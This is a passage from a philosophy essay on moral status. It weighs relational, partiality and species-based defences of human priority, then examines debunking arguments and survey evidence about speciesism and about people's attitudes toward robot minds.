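The main objection to the view is that it seems to imply that beings can lose their moral standing through neglect. A resident whom everyone has forgotten can still be wronged, and forgetting her is one of the wrongs. It would be perverse if a company could avoid obligations to its machines by making sure nobody grew fond of them.

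Coeckelbergh and Gunkel can say that we ought to be open to others and that neglect is a failure to respond to a claim that already exists, so standing need not depend on how much people happen to care. The forgotten resident then keeps her moral standing, but something about *her* must give her that claim, since we have no such duty to a forgotten umbrella. If it is her ability to suffer or to call for help, her standing depends on a quality after all. The relational view may explain how people come to notice moral standing better than it explains what gives someone that standing.

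### Partiality and higher status

Partiality gives reasons only to people in a particular relationship, as when a parent has reason to save her own child first, whereas higher status is a claim about the being itself and so should matter to everyone. Jeff McMahan's *Our Fellow Creatures* (2005) uses this distinction to explain why many defenders of human priority appeal to status. They think it would be seriously wrong for anyone to kill a human as a means of saving several others, whatever abilities that human lacks. A reason based on a relationship can't support this view, because it gives people outside the relationship no reason to refrain. These defenders therefore claim that belonging to the human species itself confers status, and that this gives reasons to all moral agents.

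An outsider's choice is therefore a good test of each defence. Suppose an alien with no ties to humans or machines finds the porter and his silicon double in the flooded basement and has time to save only one.

| Defence | Should the alien save the porter first? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Williams's loyalty | No reason to | Partiality only |
| Species-typical view | Only if the double counts as belonging to a kind that normally lacks such a mind | Higher status |
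| Diamond's account | Perhaps, if the alien has come to share our idea of a human being and the double falls outside it | Neither, quite |
| Setiya's humanism | Left open, since it concerns our reasons and rights against *us* | At least partiality, plus rights that bind other humans |
| Relational view | Depends on how the alien has lived with each of them | No priority for humans as such |

On Williams's view, the alien could also be loyal to its own species, much as most participants in *Humans first* wanted non-human rescuers to save their own kind when they had to choose. Grau says only that being human can count morally. He doesn't claim that humans have higher status either, and accepts that in some circumstances a non-human might have equal or even higher status.

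Partiality can justify the firefighter in saving the porter first, but not much of what people do to machines. A mother may save her own child before a stranger's, but she may not own the stranger's child or make that child work for her own. If the double has the same status as the porter, humans may still be loyal to one another, but they have no right to buy the double, wipe its memory or send it into a radioactive mine in their place.

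## What findings about attitudes can show about moral status

The philosophers who disagree about the porter's silicon double all rely on intuitions at some point. Williams appeals to our intuitions about people trapped in a burning building, and Kagan appeals to our intuitions about an innocent and a guilty prisoner. Psychologists have measured and partly explained intuitions like these, which raises the question of whether explaining an intuition can show that it is right or wrong.

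Findings about attitudes can't directly show what moral status anyone has. Suppose most people would save the porter before his double because he is human. They could still be making a moral mistake. As Hopster (2019) points out in *The Speciesism Debate*, speciesism wouldn't be correct just because most people were speciesists. To get from "people favour humans because of X" to a conclusion about what humans deserve, we need a further claim about X, such as that it matters morally or that it tends to mislead people.

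If X is a judged quality, the further claim may be easy to accept, because hardly anyone denies that it matters whether a being can suffer. Someone who puts the porter first because she thinks machines feel nothing is giving a relevant reason, and it is a good one if she is right. Psychologists can show that her preference depends on this belief, but not that the belief is true.

### Explaining an intuition away

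A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. Against the preference for humans, it goes like this:

1. X causes people's intuition that humans matter more.
2. X is morally irrelevant, or is an unreliable guide to what is right.
3. So the intuition carries no weight.

François Jaquet, who has done most to develop debunking arguments against speciesism, explains their limits with the example of Pam, who comes home and sees a kangaroo at her kitchen table. She then remembers eating mushrooms that make people hallucinate marsupials. She should stop trusting what she sees, but she hasn't learned that there is no kangaroo. In the same way, a successful debunking argument removes a reason to think that humans matter more, without showing that they don't.

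"X" can mean either the feature people respond to, such as someone's being human, or the process that makes them respond to it, such as guilt or group loyalty. *Humans first* was mainly about the feature. If X is mere species membership, the second premise is that species membership is morally irrelevant, so the argument assumes its own conclusion. Williams denies that premise, since he treats "it's a human being" as a reason in itself. He could accept every result in *Humans first* and reply that people respond to species because they should.

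Kahane and Caviola set out a version of the argument that covers both meanings. Its first premise is that the intuition reflects concern for mere species membership and is driven by group self-interest, a taste for social hierarchy and discomfort about eating meat. They call this premise "premature and too strong", because many things shape people's intuitions and some of them may be relevant. They conclude instead that biases have exaggerated the difference people see between humans and animals, so a defensible view would make it considerably smaller. This conclusion seems reasonable, but it depends on a moral judgement about which influences are biases.

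Part of their evidence is that speciesism correlates with other prejudices. In a study of 257 people, speciesism correlated at 0.32 with racism, 0.41 with sexism and 0.42 with the belief that stronger groups should dominate weaker ones. Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 18% of the variation in speciesism. Two attitudes can also share a source without both being wrong, as when an anxious person fears both flying and driving on ice.

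### Discomfort about eating meat

In *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, Jaquet criticises how people come to believe that animals don't matter much, so he doesn't need to assume that species is morally irrelevant. He argues that meat-eaters relieve their discomfort about harming animals both by playing down the animals' minds and by deciding that animals don't matter much. People would find that belief convenient whether or not it was true, so their holding it is poor evidence for it.

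Jaquet and Florian Cova tested the idea in three online experiments. In the third, meat-eaters answered questions about their diet and then read either an ethical or a health argument for giving up meat. Those who read the ethical argument agreed *more* with statements such as "We should always elevate human interests over the interests of animals." The other two experiments, one using a description of a vegetarian and the other a description of farm conditions, had similar results.

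In their direct reply, *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?*, Hill and Bertrand (2020) suggest that people are already speciesist and that the discomfort only makes them more so. This fits the data, since the comparison groups also gave speciesist answers. Jaquet had anticipated this point. He argues that the comparison groups ate meat too, so they presumably felt some of the same discomfort. He adds that the 81 vegetarians in the experiments somewhat disagreed with the statements on average. But people who don't think humans matter more have a stronger reason to become vegetarians, so their belief may have led to their diet.

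Better evidence comes from a study Jaquet cites in which people learned how intelligent tapirs or pigs were. The information changed their view of the moral standing of tapirs but not of pigs, which many of them presumably ate. Convenience seems to affect what people believe about animals, but it is much less clear whether it is the main cause. Across Jaquet and Cova's experiments, the correlation between how often people ate meat and how speciesist they were was only 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in speciesism.

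Hopster also thinks the weight of this cause is hard to estimate, and notes that Singer defines speciesism in terms of similar interests, while Jaquet does not. Someone who agrees that human interests should come first because she thinks they are usually greater may not be a speciesist in Singer's sense.

Jaquet's fallback is the weaker claim that a belief loses some of its justification if convenience shapes it at all. This is hard to dispute, and it gives meat-eaters a reason to be less confident in their belief, though not to give it up.

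### Loyalty to the group

Jaquet's second argument threatens Williams's view more, because it is about loyalty itself. In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, he argues that people rank humans above animals largely because of tribalism, an evolved tendency to favour one's own group. Very little is needed to trigger this tendency. In one experiment he describes, people favoured their own group when handing out money, even though they knew that researchers had assigned the groups at random.

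He gives two reasons for distrusting moral beliefs that come from tribalism. Tribalism evolved because it helped our ancestors cooperate, which has nothing to do with whether the beliefs are true. It has also produced many false beliefs, including racist ones.

The first reason may also count against the belief that parents owe their children special care, since parents' devotion to their children evolved too. Jaquet answers that this devotion comes from a different mechanism, but he allows that its evolution might discredit beliefs about special duties to family. Many readers will be more confident that they owe their own children special care than that evolution makes moral beliefs unreliable, and they could reasonably reject the argument for that reason.

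The second reason depends on how broadly we describe the process. Favouring one's own group has an appalling record, but favouring human beings in particular has a different one, and Williams and Singer disagree about whether it is bad. Jaquet can fairly reply that the same psychology seems to underlie both, though this reply relies on a theory of how the mind sorts people into groups, which further research might revise.

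Jaquet also combines his two arguments. Let C₁ be how confident someone is that humans matter more, from 0 to 1. Let C₂ be the part of that confidence that comes from discomfort about meat, and C₃ the part that comes from tribalism. The most confidence she could justifiably have is then

C₁ − (C₂ + C₃)

Jaquet thinks the result is probably below 0.5, in which case she should no longer hold the belief. If C₁ is 0.9 and the other two quantities are 0.3 each, the result is 0.3. But if they are 0.1 and 0.2, the result is 0.6 and she can keep the belief. The experiments don't measure either of these two quantities. The two causes may also overlap. For example, people may be able to ease their discomfort about meat only because they already see animals as outsiders. Adding the two quantities would then count the overlap twice.

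### Denying and crediting robot minds

As with animals people eat, one could argue that people doubt robots have minds because the doubt makes robots easier to use. If so, the doubt would not be evidence that robots lack minds, since convenience is a poor guide to whether something has a mind. This argument doesn't assume anything about whether species matters. Its weak point is the claim that convenience causes the doubt.

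The main evidence is the radioactive-mine experiment, in which the story slightly lowered people's ratings of how well a robot would understand harm to itself. People who read nothing about mines already rated the robot slightly below the midpoint. So Hill and Bertrand's objection applies here too, and a convenient motive may only have deepened an existing doubt. One could answer, as Jaquet does about meat-eaters, that everyone who uses machines has some motive to think machines have no feelings, but the experiment didn't test this. One small effect in one experiment is a reason to re-examine our doubts about robot minds, but not to dismiss them. The mimicry argument also gives those doubts some independent support.

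The same test applies to people who believe that a machine does have a mind. Suppose a resident of the care home becomes convinced that the robot is fond of her because it has a kind face and a gentle voice. Faces and voices are a fairly good guide to feeling in humans and many animals, whose bodies and brains are built in similar ways. But a robot's designers can give it a new face or voice without changing anything else about it. So her belief is no better founded than that of a manager who decides the robot feels nothing because he wants to run it all night. She may also have a motive, if she is lonely and would like the robot to care.

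In experiments so far, a human face and an expressive voice each raised ratings of a machine's mind only a little. Fluent writing may have a larger effect, since readers of the break-up advice were on average neutral about whether an AI author seemed to share the friend's feelings. Participants responded only to a picture, a recording or some short texts, and months of conversation with a companion chatbot might affect people much more.

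Anyone who uses a debunking argument against the sceptical manager's belief should therefore accept one against the trusting resident's. If both arguments succeed, people's attitudes are not evidence of whether the robot has a mind.

### Reasons that don't move most people

Caviola and colleagues say that psychology cannot resolve the dispute over moral status but can show when philosophers' reasons for giving humans priority differ from most people's. Their main example is the species-typical view of Cohen, Finnis and Scanlon, which participants' choices about extraterrestrials did not significantly support. These philosophers may still be right about what matters, but they can't claim to be describing what ordinary people already think.

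Another example from Kahane and Caviola concerns "Kantianism for people, utilitarianism for animals", an idea that Robert Nozick raised without endorsing. On this view, we may kill one rabbit to save five but not one person to save five, and several philosophers have assumed that this is common sense. In one study, 603 Americans rated killing or destroying ten things to save a hundred of the same type, from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). The averages were 3.28 for humans, 4.70 for dogs and pigs, and 5.83 for paintings and chairs. People seem to give animals some protection too, which undermines the assumption that Nozick's formula is common sense.

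Even the chairs were rated below 7, the top of the scale. Some participants may avoid the ends of a scale, but Kahane and Caviola think people are very slightly opposed even to destroying objects. If they are right, mild reluctance to destroy a robot is weak evidence that anyone sees it as a moral patient.

Jaquet, in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, draws a stronger conclusion from such mismatches. He argues that a feature can justify only discrimination based on that feature. On his view, if the firefighter saves the porter because he is human, the porter's ability to reason can't justify what she did. But her choice could still be the right one, just as a driver who slows down at a junction for a bad reason, such as superstition, still does what a careful driver would do.

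The mismatch may be smaller with machines. People who preferred humans to "perfect" robots often mentioned consciousness, as many philosophers would. But they may have had the preference first and found the reason afterwards.

### Averages and samples

A debunking argument about "our" intuition assumes that most of us share it, and an average can't show that. Suppose the average answer is 3 on a seven-point scale where 4 is a tie and lower numbers favour the human. Everyone may have answered 3, or a third may have answered 1, because they think humans are worth far more, while the rest answered 4. In the second case, an explanation of why a third of people favour humans would not explain the answers of the other two-thirds.

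Something like this happened when participants in *Humans first* advised an Atlan who could save either a human or a member of a third species. The average answer slightly favoured the human, but 72% wanted the Atlan to toss a coin. Participants in Kahane and Caviola's vaccine study were divided too. Most refused to kill ten humans however many it would save, but those who gave a number said about 200 on average. When the victims were animals, 25% to 39% refused altogether, depending on the species. Those who refused seem to be applying a rule and the others weighing harms and benefits, and no single theory describes both.

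Summaries in words can also leave out minorities. The study of children and sinking boats reported that almost all adults would save one human over 100 dogs. Kahane and Caviola put the figure at 61% for dogs and 77% for pigs.

The results also depend on who takes part. The Americans in *Humans first* came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and the recruiting service accepted only people who had completed at least 500 tasks, with more than 96% of their work approved. After the attention checks, the results describe attentive Americans with a lot of practice at online tasks. A larger sample recruited the same way would give more precise figures for that group, but it wouldn't be more representative of people in general.

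Kahane and Caviola describe a study in which 208 students on the Oxford campus were told about a planned programme of painful medical research, which was fictional. The students could give part of their £3 payment to a campaign against it. They gave an average of 52p when the research subjects were to be human infants and 21p when they were to be young pigs. So the preference for humans can affect how people spend real money, at least among students at one British university.

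Generalising about machines is riskier. In the survey of attitudes to AI, the belief that machines can have something like a spirit was one of the better predictors of moral concern. If that belief is more common in some countries than in the United States, American answers may be a poor guide to how people there would treat a robot.
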